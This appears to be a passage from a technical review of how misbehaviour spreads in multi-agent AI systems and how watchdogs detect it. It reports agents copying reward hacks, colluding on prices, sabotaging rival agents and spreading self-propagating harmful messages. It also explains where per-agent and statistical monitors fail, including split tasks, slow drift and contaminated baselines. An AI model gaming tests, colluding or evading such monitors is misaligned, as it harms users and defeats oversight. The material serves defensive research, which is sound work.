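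But a replay can't show what live agents would do after a check blocked their message, and they might well look for another route. The version in the replay also had no delegation or permits. The claim that inherited constraints prevent violations so far rests on argument, including a short proof that assumes every critical action goes through the check and each rule's condition correctly judges the action's effects. The paper concedes that an instruction like "be careful with this data" is hard to turn into such a condition.

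### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), every agent had the rule in its instructions, but most broke it after seeing a teammate do so, a result that drift can't explain.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, filing the design and predictions before collecting data. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent that made the faulty test pass was cheating, a case of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading). In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of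 their teammates' code, usually with a label on each entry. Code that passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted".

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record but not the sentence. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

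Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well. Vaid offers two compatible explanations: the "accepted" label works as permission, and the code shows agents how to cheat. A rejection withdraws the permission but leaves the code available to copy. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better, though nobody has tested it in this setting.

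To see how far one cheat could travel, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of cheaters among the rest was 11% in the first round after the cheat and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, the others 2%. (This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because apart from the planted cheater, the experiment did not control who had a cheating neighbour.)

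Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. When both problems came up in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

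Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and about four fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Claude models can still pick up bad behaviour from other agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents example solutions from a small model that had learned to cheat during training. Claude Opus 4.7 copied its main trick in up to 85% of submissions and Claude Opus 5 in up to 17%, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. A model's good behaviour in one group seems to be a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

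### Groups that follow their own majority

Agents can copy each other even when no cheating is involved and they have no reason to. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), the agents had only each other's opinions to go on. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, from immigration policy to cats versus dogs, mostly with 50 agents at a time. At each step, they showed one agent a list of what all the others supported and asked which side it wanted to support.

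Let m be the number of agents backing side A minus the number backing side B, divided by the total, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For nearly all models and topics, the probability that the next agent chose A fitted one formula:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own bias towards A. With invented values of β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group picks A with probability 0.60. If 90% of the group backs B, m = −0.8 and the probability falls to 0.06. So a group that starts mostly on B stays there, although the same agents would normally settle on A from an even start.

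The same equation, which physicists also use for magnets, predicts when a group can get stuck like this. β must be greater than 1, and |h| must be less than √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β), which is about 0.27 for β = 2. The condition held for more than 60% of the topics with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

Outsiders can exploit this. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, and on one topic the group kept the stubborn agents' view even after the researchers withdrew them. In some cases, a stubborn group less than 10% as large as the population was enough. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, though, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change.

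In this paper, "misaligned" means only that a group ended up opposite to where it would have gone from an even start, which matters little if the topic is cats and dogs. The agents also had no memory, task or evidence, so following the majority was not unreasonable. The experiment shows that conformity can override a model's leaning, but not that a group with a real job and a written rule would drop the rule as easily.

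The effect was temporary in a test closer to real work. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had 12 agents, all running on a small Llama model, decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. They then replaced six with agents that always argued for dismissal. Dismissals rose, but the average returned to near its old level after honest agents replaced the attackers, whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30. This fits the theory of De Marzo and colleagues, in which groups can also recover under some conditions.

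Testing one agent alone was still misleading. A lone agent would dismiss two alerts with nearly equal probability (0.39 and 0.34), but in the group the probabilities differed by 0.28, and the second alert became the more likely to be dismissed. The agents were instructed to conform, since the prompt rewarded them for matching their partners.

However, recovering from a direct attack doesn't prove that a population is stable. According to *Indirect tipping* (2026), a committed minority that can't move a population straight to its preferred convention may still move it there through intermediate conventions.

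### Identical choices, shared prices and turf wars

Copies of one model can fail together without influencing each other. In the August 2026 experiments that included the hunt for security holes, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The duplicate names were only a nuisance, but the same tendency to make identical choices did more damage when agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all wrote programs that requested a slot about 30 times a second. One agent doing this would hardly have mattered, but in one run the group sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted.

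Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. The agents all had the same wholesale cost, and each had to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. A seller that matches a competitor's price looks ordinary, and the harm to customers appears only when all the sellers do it.

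In another experiment, the harm came from instructions that were each legitimate but conflicted with one another. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same Python program into a different language, and none knew at first about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With every model tested, the agents soon mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

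### Evidence that the damage can be limited

With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most turf wars ended by force or were never resolved. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, in which the agents typically explained their conflicting orders, cleaned up the sabotage and asked a human to decide. Some of these truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set, though those users might have wanted a say in the decision.

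*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that bad ideas needn't spread between agents. It developed messages designed to make each agent pass them on, using a language model to mutate the most successful ones over many generations. Some messages promoted an ideology, and others called for an action, such as deleting a user's files.

Several messages written to spread themselves did so in a six-agent coding team and along chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their context between meetings. But harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely in the chains. Agents with a task often got distracted and didn't pass the message on. Adding a paragraph to the agent's standing instructions that warned about ideas that try to spread themselves stopped the spread almost entirely, even when the researchers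 bred new messages to get past it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful.

Warnings also reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. With one cheater in the record and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, the number fell to 12, and after two warnings it fell to 2. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. This may help explain why agents in a research swarm at Google DeepMind could report cheating but not stop it.

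These results suggest that spread is fairly easy to prevent if someone anticipates it and warns early. Anderson agrees that the risk is easy to mitigate for now, but suggests that laboratory messages may not resemble the ideas that would spread in a real swarm. When OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, for instance, one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. No self-copying message was needed, so a warning about such messages might not have helped.

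A warning or a better-behaved model would not have prevented the split order either, because nobody in that story copied a bad habit or gave in to pressure.

### What only a view of the whole group can reveal

Some of these failures are visible in a single agent's trace. Vaid's reviewer recognised 171 of 172 cheats by reading one submission at a time, and a check in an agent's loop could block a command that disables a colleague's account. But a per-agent check doesn't show whether a case is isolated or one of many, so the firm can't tell from it whether to correct one agent or clean up the record that all the agents read.

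A monitor that read each agent's trace perfectly would still miss the split order, because the violation exists only in the sum. It would also miss the matching prices and the flood of job requests. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow agents one at a time fail against attackers who divide up a harmful task. Catching this kind of violation requires reading several agents' traces together or keeping a shared total, as the governance layer would.

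A watchdog also has to identify which events belong together. If the firm's watchdog added up every order in a week, it would flag printer paper and a forklift service as one large purchase. If it added up only orders to the same supplier, it would miss a split purchase whenever the planner happened to send each ordering agent to a different shop. A purchase number on both orders would solve this, provided the planner attaches the same number whenever it splits a job.

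## What counts as an anomaly in an agent's behaviour

Once the firm's watchdog can tell which events belong together, it still needs a standard for deciding that something is wrong. Papers on monitoring call almost anything a watchdog might flag an anomaly, but the word covers three different things:

- An agent breaks a stated rule, for example by ordering a 7,200-euro laser cutter without approval.
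- An agent departs from a statistical norm, for example by paying forty invoices in a run when it usually pays five.
- An agent pursues a wrong aim, for example by steering orders to a supplier that hid instructions in its web page.

Published definitions of an anomaly tend to mix up unusual behaviour and faulty behaviour. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) calls a run normal only if its tool calls follow patterns from earlier runs and make sense together. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) counts any event that disrupts a task or prevents its completion, so a network failure is an anomaly, but a fraud that doesn't disrupt the task may not be. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) had teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles and counted every failed action as an anomaly. On one kind of reasoning step, agents running on GPT-4.1 succeeded only 41.5%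 of the time, so most of their attempts counted as anomalies.

### Three hard cases

The differences matter most in cases like these (all invented):

- A pipe bursts on a Sunday. The manager approves a 9,000-euro pump, and the ordering agent buys it from a supplier the firm has never used.
- For months, the ordering agent has split large purchases into orders of 4,000 euros each, and nobody has approved any of them.
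- The supplier researcher collects three quotes, as always, and recommends one for 3,000 euros. It prefers that supplier because of hidden text on the supplier's website.

| | Breaks a stated rule | Departs from the norm | Wrong aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency pump | No | Yes | No |
| Habitual splitting | Yes | No | No |
| Planted preference | No | No | Yes |

The statistical standard does worst here because it flags the only harmless case and misses both harmful ones. It is still useful, since many real failures do look unusual, but an unusual run is only a reason to look more closely.

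Harmless behaviour that resembles an attack is hard for detectors to classify. *AgentDrift*, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs by Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), has a separate category for such runs. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents a detector trained on this data, gives the examples of an email containing a genuine security warning and an audit address inside the user's own organisation. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a simple detector on the benchmark. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of the harmless lookalikes. A language model that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used to screen their data also mistook lookalikes for attacks.

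Sometimes an anomaly cannot be identified from behaviour alone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on finding unapproved agents on company computers, compares an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections, but to a different remote service. A detector that ignores the service must flag both or neither, and whether the agent is allowed on the computer depends on company policy. Similarly, the traces of two pump orders may be identical except that one includes a valid approval number.

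A wrong aim is even harder to define. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines drift using the set of all acceptable ways to carry out a task. Drift begins at step d if the run matched one of them until then and can no longer follow any of them afterwards. Later steps may still look legitimate, because an attacker's goal can require some of the same calls as the user's. The definition is precise, but applying it directly requires a list of every acceptable run, and even a small purchase can be completed correctly in hundreds of ways.

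*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) also labels runs by how faithful they are to the original task, and the runs that drift from the task look consistent with it in their early steps. In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's tests, a simple classifier missed most attacks in which the agent spent some of its steps after the injection on its original task. It caught 88.0% of attacks in which the agent served the attacker from the injection onwards, but only 23.1% of those in which the agent continued its task for a while before acting on the injection, and 8.2% of those in which it obeyed for a step or two and then returned to its task.

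A run can also be wrong without any attacker. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe an agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Every step completes successfully, so a conventional monitor reports nothing. In another example, a user asks an agent to keep a medical appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but the agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. Here the user had stated a rule, so a check on the order of the two calls would catch the mistake.

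### Checking the sequence of calls: TraceAegis

Order is what TraceAegis checks first. The system learns from the tool calls in past runs that its operator considers normal. It needs only the calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order, all of which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It builds a profile in three steps:

1. It gives each tool a level, based on where the tool comes in past runs. Tools that agents use in either order share a level.
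2. It splits each run into short chains that go down the levels one at a time.
3. A language model writes a rule for each chain, stating the conditions under which the agent took the action, and then merges the rules of chains that use the same tools.

One of the test agents sends patients to hospital departments. It looks up the accepted symptom keywords, finds the matching departments, and fetches each department's checklist. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may fetch the orthopaedic and psychiatric checklists in either order. TraceAegis splits both sequences into the same two chains, so the order doesn't matter. From cases of knee pain and arm pain, TraceAegis derives the rule that either complaint can lead to orthopaedics.

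When a new run arrives, the structural check tests whether each chain has occurred before. A run that fetches the orthopaedic checklist before looking up any symptoms fails. If the structure passes, a language model does the semantic check by comparing the run's conditions with the learned rule. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department has a familiar structure but fails this check.

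Liu, Ruan and colleagues built a dataset from this agent and from a procurement agent at a simulated car manufacturer. The procurement agent finds the division responsible for an item, classifies the budget as small or large, picks a sourcing method and submits the request. Each scenario has 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs have unfamiliar, malicious call sequences. The other half have familiar sequences but contain a wrong decision, such as sending a request for a supplier audit to the equipment division.

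On the procurement data, with GPT-OSS-120B as the language model, TraceAegis caught 280 of the 300 abnormal runs. Its reported precision implies that it flagged about 6% of the normal runs in the test. The same model without TraceAegis caught only 147, though it also raised fewer false alarms, at about 2%. (Half of the runs in the test were abnormal, which makes precision look better than it would at a real firm.)

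TraceAegis's structural check caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of five models. Its semantic check, which looks for wrong decisions in familiar sequences, caught 130 of 150 with GPT-OSS-120B but only 64 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. The structural check is therefore likely to carry over between models better than the semantic one.

TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 manipulated call sequences in an authorised attack exercise at a technology company. In one of them, a hidden instruction made an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities write its report before it had finished verifying its findings, although no single call looked suspicious.

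However, the dataset treats new sequences as malicious and has no category for new but proper runs, so we can't tell from the results how TraceAegis would handle the emergency pump. If the purchase needed a chain of calls that had never occurred before, the structural check would flag it. An earlier emergency in the records might not help, because the language model is instructed to keep the conditions that most examples share and remove outliers when it merges rules.

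### Finding the faulty step: TrajAD

When a watchdog only flags a run, somebody still has to work out what went wrong. If it can identify the first faulty step, the agent can go back to just before that step instead of starting again. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to identify that step.

TrajBench is a dataset of 63,484 agent runs, half of them anomalous, from mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. The anomalous runs were made from successful ones by inserting an error at a chosen step and having a language model continue as if the error were real, so the location of each error is known. People who reviewed a sample of 500 agreed with the stated location in 94.5% of cases.

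The anomalies fall into three types, in roughly equal numbers. In a task failure, the agent reasons badly or makes a wrong call. In an inefficient run, it reaches the goal with unnecessary steps. In an unwarranted continuation, it keeps going when the task is impossible or already finished. In the purchasing firm, these could be an order for the wrong machine, a repeated request for the same quote, and a search for suppliers after the manager has cancelled the purchase.

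The trained model, based on Qwen3-4B, reads the run so far and returns a verdict and a step number. Training raised its detection rate from 69.0% to 82.5% and its precision from 79.1% to 82.9%. It improved much more at finding the faulty step, from 5.5% to 53.8%. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step number and roughly described the actual error. Liu, Zhang and colleagues required the description because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing.

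Some of this skill carries over to unfamiliar work. When the training data left out the simulated physical tasks, the model still detected anomalies in them almost as well as a model trained on them, but it located only 38.3% of the errors, compared with 52.5%. In Ma and colleagues' multi-agent puzzles, detectors were generally slightly worse at catching the first error in a chain than similar errors that occurred alone. They were better at catching errors in the middle. A watchdog may therefore detect the effects of a mistake before the mistake itself, and returning to the step it flagged would leave the original mistake in place.

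TrajAD also defines inefficiency very broadly, as any run where a shorter one would have achieved the same result. A supplier researcher that requests a fourth quote and then picks the first would count as anomalous. That may matter to whoever pays for the computing, but it has little to do with safety. None of the three anomaly types is a deliberate attack, so a firm that wants protection from planted instructions can't rely on these results. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes two practical drawbacks too: TrajAD needs labelled training data and has to run a language model for every check.

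### Scoring how unusual a run is

Statistical scoring avoids both drawbacks. The watchdog takes a few measurements of each run, estimates their usual values from past runs, and scores how far a new run is from those values. For example, it might measure how many tool calls the payments agent makes in a run and the mean amount it pays. In this invented example, past runs average 20 calls with a standard deviation of 4, and the mean payment averages 1,000 euros with a standard deviation of 200.

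The simplest method scores each measurement separately, but this misses unusual combinations. Suppose the agent normally makes more calls when the amounts are larger, because it looks up more approvals, and the correlation between the two measurements is 0.8. A run with 28 calls and a mean amount of 1,400 euros is then fairly ordinary, but a run with 12 calls and the same mean is suspicious, since the agent may have skipped the lookups. Separate scoring would rate both runs as equally unusual, because each is exactly two standard deviations from the average on both measurements.

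The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of measurements for the new run, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. The small T turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. With two measurements, the formula becomes

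D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the averages in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. For the two runs:

| | z₁ (calls) | z₂ (amount) | D² | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 calls, 1,400 euros | 2 | 2 | (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 12 calls, 1,400 euros | −2 | 2 | (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40 | 6.3 |

If the measurements follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 11% of ordinary runs lie further out than 2.1, and about 1% further out than 3. With a threshold of 3, the watchdog ignores the first run and flags the second. Payments rarely follow a neat bell curve, so it's safer to set the threshold from good runs that weren't used to calculate the averages.

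The score doesn't reflect why a run deviated. If the agent pays for the emergency pump in a separate run with 28 calls, the distance is 64, about ten times the distance for the run that may have skipped its checks. Adding a measurement for missing approvals would help, but the watchdog would then be partly checking a rule.

### A lightweight watchdog tested on 2,823 runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026) tests how far this approach can go without a language model in the watchdog. The study covers 2,823 runs with three agent frameworks, three small local models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. At every step, the watchdog receives a numerical fingerprint of the step's text, measures of the model's uncertainty about its words, and data such as the tool used, the time taken and any error.

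The main monitor is an echo-state network, a network with fixed random connections that retains a trace of earlier steps. Only its final layer learns, from healthy runs alone, to predict the next step's telemetry. The monitor turns the prediction error into a surprise score zₜ and adds up the excess over an allowance κ:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

This running total, known as CUSUM, picks up small deviations that persist. If κ is 0.5 and the surprise stays at 1.5, the total rises by 1 per step and passes a threshold of 5 at the sixth step, even if no single step would have raised an alarm. The monitor takes about 200 microseconds per step.

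Dubey compared the main monitor with a baseline that uses the Mahalanobis distance, has no memory of earlier steps and needs about a fiftieth of the computation. Among 1,002 runs with a deliberately inserted failure, both caught 372, only the main monitor caught 273, only the baseline caught 57, and neither caught 300. The main monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than the baseline's when nine or more steps remained after the failure began, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer remained. On the datasets with short runs, a variant of the baseline ranked failures better than the main monitor did. For a payments agent that finishes in a few steps, the main monitor may not be worth the extra computation.

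Detection also varied greatly with the type of failure. Across nine datasets from live agents, where the failure type was present, the main monitor caught these shares:

| Failure | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors cascade | 17–100% |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor did poorly on the last two because corrupted content doesn't always change how the agent behaves. Dubey therefore added content checks, such as whether a result is in a valid format and whether it relates to the query. In 58 runs where a tool returned malformed JSON (a common format for structured data), these checks raised the detection rate to 90%, compared with 7% for the baseline and 14% for the main monitor. Across all content failures, the rate rose less, from 27% to 58%.

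The monitors missed some kinds of failure. Those that score the surprise of single steps all failed to detect slow drift towards another goal. To detect a wrong but plausible number, such as an invoice for 3,400 euros that should read 2,400, the watchdog needs an outside source to compare it with, because the error can't be detected from telemetry. The monitors also ranked 11 naturally occurring failures no better than chance. In seven of these, the agent stopped without an answer, and a five-line check for an empty ending caught all seven.

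Simple rules also did well in Dubey's comparison. A program that recalculated the totals agents reported caught 60% of failures, or 96% when it also checked that the agent had made every required call. It raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of the 63 healthy runs. Dubey had written the rules after looking at failures in the same data, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93% of failures with no false alarms. When someone can state what a correct run must contain, checking for that works better than measuring how unusual the run looks.

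Often nobody can say exactly what counts as an anomaly, and labelled examples of bad behaviour are then the next best thing. Ma and colleagues compared 25 detection methods on their puzzle data by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. Methods that learned only from normal actions reached 0.70 at best. The best score rose to 0.80 with labels for 5% of the anomalies, and to 0.88 with full labels. Without labelled anomalies, errors that ruined a puzzle were often harder to detect than errors that did no lasting harm, because each fatal step looked plausible when it was taken. These scores measure how well the methods detect anomalies in individual actions, so they are of little use for judging how well the methods would detect anomalies that exist only between agents.

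### When the baseline contains bad behaviour

All these statistical methods need a baseline of past runs, and they usually assume that the baseline contains no anomalies. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that real training data often contains undetected anomalies, and that studies of the problem typically test contamination of up to 20%.

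In the payments example, even a little contamination of the baseline can hide an anomaly. Suppose the agent had already skipped the lookups in a tenth of the baseline runs, with 12 calls and a mean of 1,400 euros each time. These runs shift the averages towards their own values and weaken the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.29. Another run of the same kind then has a distance of 2.7 instead of 6.3, which is below the threshold of 3, so the watchdog lets it through. The same would happen if all these runs were more extreme. If identical runs make up a share p of the baseline, their distance can never exceed √[(1 − p)/p], which is 3 when p is a tenth.

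Experiments on other kinds of data are consistent with this arithmetic. *IMPACT* (2026), on anomalies in time series, added known anomalies to the training data so that they made up 2% to 10% of it. Existing detectors got steadily worse as the share rose, because they learned to accept anything that resembled those anomalies. The design of TraceAegis has a similar weakness. New runs can add to the relations it has learned between tools but can never remove any, so a bad run in the original records could have a permanent effect.

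One remedy is to clean the data first. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains a network to reproduce its input and tracks how well it reproduces each example early in training. It then removes examples that fall in sparsely populated regions, without needing to know how many anomalies there are. This suits isolated incidents, but runs that split purchases would form a dense region, so the cleaning would probably keep them and might remove the emergency pump instead. Somebody has to compare the past runs with the rule to find a common bad habit.

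### When the work changes

Even a clean baseline goes out of date. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because the firm opens a second warehouse and places more orders. In concept drift, the right response to the same input changes, for example because the firm lowers the approval limit to 3,000 euros. An unapproved order for 4,000 euros, which was allowed under the old limit, is then a violation, even though it looks as normal as before.

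An agent's behaviour can also shift when the model's provider releases an update, even if the firm has changed nothing. Dubey measured the effect of replacing the model entirely. A monitor calibrated on one small model and applied to another had an AUROC of 0.527, close to chance, and flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy runs of the new model, its AUROC was 0.885.

New tools cause similar problems. Abbasi and colleagues simulated a firm replacing its tools by hiding the names of known tools from their detectors. With every name hidden, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding a fifth of the tool names at random during training kept the rate between about 5% and 7%. Adjusting the threshold afterwards worked less well. In a test with unfamiliar tools and tasks, they reset the threshold using 200 unlabelled runs. One detector still flagged 22%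 to 31% of harmless runs, while another caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, assuming that 2% of the runs were attacks.

Some agents have no stable period from which a watchdog could learn their normal behaviour. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the conversations meant to represent steady behaviour deteriorated from the first turn. In most configurations, no threshold for one of the quality measures could keep false alarms to the target of 5%. For an agent that works in one long conversation, a watchdog may therefore need to compare the tenth hour with the tenth hour of earlier conversations.

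Updating the baseline automatically can turn gradual misbehaviour into the new norm. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a detector for agents in everyday use, instead has users mark each alert as right or wrong. A wrong alert multiplies the weight of the example that triggered it by 0.7, and a right one multiplies it by 1.1. The software tests the old and new sets of examples against each other before any change takes effect. Careless reviews are hard to reverse, because undoing three mistaken dismissals takes about eleven confirmed alerts.

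If the watchdog is a language model, alarms may increase because the watchdog has changed rather than the agents. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of cases with human verdicts and having the judging model reassess them from time to time. If its scores on these cases change, the judge has changed. The purchasing firm could do this with a few dozen old orders, though it would have to review the human verdicts whenever it changed the approval limit.

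## Detecting errors and collusion that spread between agents

A watchdog can't detect the split workstation order by looking at any single agent's run. It needs a record of who told what to whom, which researchers usually store as a graph.

### Turning a run into a graph

A graph can represent a multi-agent run, with a new node for each agent in every round. Each node contains the text that the agent wrote, and an edge leads from one node to another if the second agent read the first one's message. Because each round has its own nodes, a watchdog can trace a claim forwards or backwards in time.

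For the split order, the graph looks like this:

- **Round 1:** the planner's node has two outgoing edges, one to ordering agent A and one to ordering agent B. Each carries half of the shopping list.
- **Round 2:** A and B each have an edge to the payments agent, carrying an invoice for 3,000 euros.
- **Round 3:** the payments agent pays both invoices.

Drawn as a graph, this forms a diamond in which two paths leave the planner and meet again at the payments agent. Every message looks normal, but both payments trace back to one request and total 6,000 euros, and no edge comes from the manager. A written rule could search for this pattern, but it would still need the purchase number to tell a split order from two unrelated ones.

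An error that spreads leaves a different pattern in the graph, in which several agents repeat a claim that came from one source. Suppose the supplier researcher wrongly reports that a supplier is certified, and the planner and the ordering agent both repeat this to the payments agent. The payments agent now has two apparent confirmations, but both paths in the graph start at the researcher's node.

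Watchdogs can look for faults at several scales. *SentinelAgent* (2025), for example, checks single nodes, single edges and whole paths.

### GUARDIAN: removing the agent that doesn't fit

Writing a rule for every bad pattern is a lot of work, and some patterns are unknown in advance. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, therefore built a detector that learns what a discussion normally looks like. It is meant for teams in which all the agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and try again. After each round, it does the following:

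1. A language model called BERT turns each agent's answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. A graph network mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, and of their neighbours in turn.
3. Another network combines the rounds so far into a compressed summary.
4. From this summary, one decoder tries to reproduce the agents' answers (as embeddings), and another tries to reproduce the links between them.
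5. GUARDIAN compares both reconstructions with the originals. An agent whose answer or links come out badly gets a high anomaly score.
6. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest score, along with its links, and the others continue.

The method relies on the summary being too small to hold everything. The network mainly keeps what most of the agents have in common, so it reproduces unusual answers poorly. Training minimises α × (error in the answers) + (1 − α) × (error in the links), plus a term that rewards compression. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. GUARDIAN needs no labelled examples because it trains on the discussion itself as it unfolds, leaving out the agents it has already removed.

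In one run, four agents disagreed about a maths problem. GUARDIAN first removed an agent that the researchers had made malicious. The other three still disagreed, and it then removed one that had made a genuine mistake. The last two agreed on the correct answer, 8.

Zhou and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on 100 questions from each benchmark, mostly with four agents. These are the shares of correct answers on the MATH benchmark with GPT-4o, which is now an old model:

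| | Agents' own errors only | One corrupted agent | Corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 52.3% | 45.2% | 51.1% |
| DyLAN | 76.4% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 78.5% | 72.1% | 78.4% |

GUARDIAN scored well above plain debate but only about two points above DyLAN, a framework for agent teams with no special defence. The lead was larger with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo (52.2% against 43.6% with one corrupted agent). Zhou and colleagues also report that GUARDIAN detected more than 80% of anomalies on average, and 94.74% at best.

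The paper describes the method's performance as consistent across team sizes, but the results don't really support this. With GPT-3.5-turbo, accuracy on MATH fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven. A simpler version that ignores earlier rounds rose from 49.3% to 53.2%, so including that history seems to hurt accuracy in larger teams.

Wrongly removing an agent does little harm in these tests, because the others are doing the same job. In the purchasing firm, removing the payments agent would stop all payments. That agent's messages also never resemble the planner's, so GUARDIAN might well flag it as an anomaly just because it does a different job.

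### Faults hidden in a few words

An embedding of a whole message can hide the part that matters. If a long, sensible comparison of suppliers ends with a request for the manager's password, the embedding will mostly reflect the comparison. To address this, *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces XG-Guard, a detector that embeds each message both as a whole and token by token.

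At each of the two levels, XG-Guard averages over all the agents to get the theme of the discussion, and then measures how far each agent is from it. It computes the theme afresh for every discussion, so medical vocabulary isn't suspicious in a medical discussion. The final score is

s = s_message + Cov(s_message, s_token) × s_token

where both scores are on a common scale and Cov is their covariance. The covariance is positive if the two levels tend to rank the agents in the same order. If they rank them in opposite orders, it is negative and reverses the token score. This matters because a few strange words can pull the token-level theme towards the attacker, which makes the honest agents look odd. In one set of tests with misused tools, XG-Guard had an AUROC of 0.99. Without the token level it had 0.91, and with a simple average of the two levels only 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

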